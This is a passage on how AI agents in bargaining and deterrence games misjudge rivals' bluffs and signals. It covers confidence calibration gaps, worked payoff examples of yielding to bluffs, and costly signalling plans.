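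Joshi's results are a warning against letting an agent act alone whenever it reports high confidence. Two of the configurations did 28 and 41 percentage points better when Joshi asked them about isolated positions than they did in real games, so an agent that gives good estimates in a questionnaire may give bad ones during a crisis. Because Jensen and colleagues found so much variation between identical runs, a tester also has to ask each question many times both before and after the refusal, since a change between two single answers could easily be noise.

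### Yielding to bluffs

An agent that has learned to treat a rival's refusal as evidence of strength can give it too much weight. It might take every refusal as proof of strength, put its chance of winning at 20%, and always back down. If three-quarters of weak rivals bluff, it then gets 0.35, when fighting would have been worth 0.41. An agent that ignores what refusals reveal loses the same 0.06 when a quarter of weak rivals bluff.

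The loss grows once rivals notice that the agent always yields. A weak rival gets 0.35 by backing down and 0.65 by bluffing successfully, so every weak rival should refuse. Refusals then give the agent no information about a rival's strength, and the agent loses 0.10 each time it yields. To make bluffing unprofitable in this example, the agent has to fight after about 64% of refusals, because a weak rival expects only 0.18 from a fight.

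A show of force does not always indicate strength either. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* analyses a defender that can commit in advance to a signalling plan. If the challenger already thinks the defender is probably strong, the least costly plan is for a strong defender to do nothing and a weak one to make the costly gesture. An agent that follows a fixed rule such as "costly actions mean strength" would misread both types of defender.

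The agent needs to know how often a rival bluffs in the current situation, which is hard to estimate from a few encounters. A single offer is weak evidence about a rival, as the developers of the GLEE agents concluded. If a rival has backed down five times in minor disputes, that record should count for much less when the rival faces a deadline and a defeat it cannot reverse.
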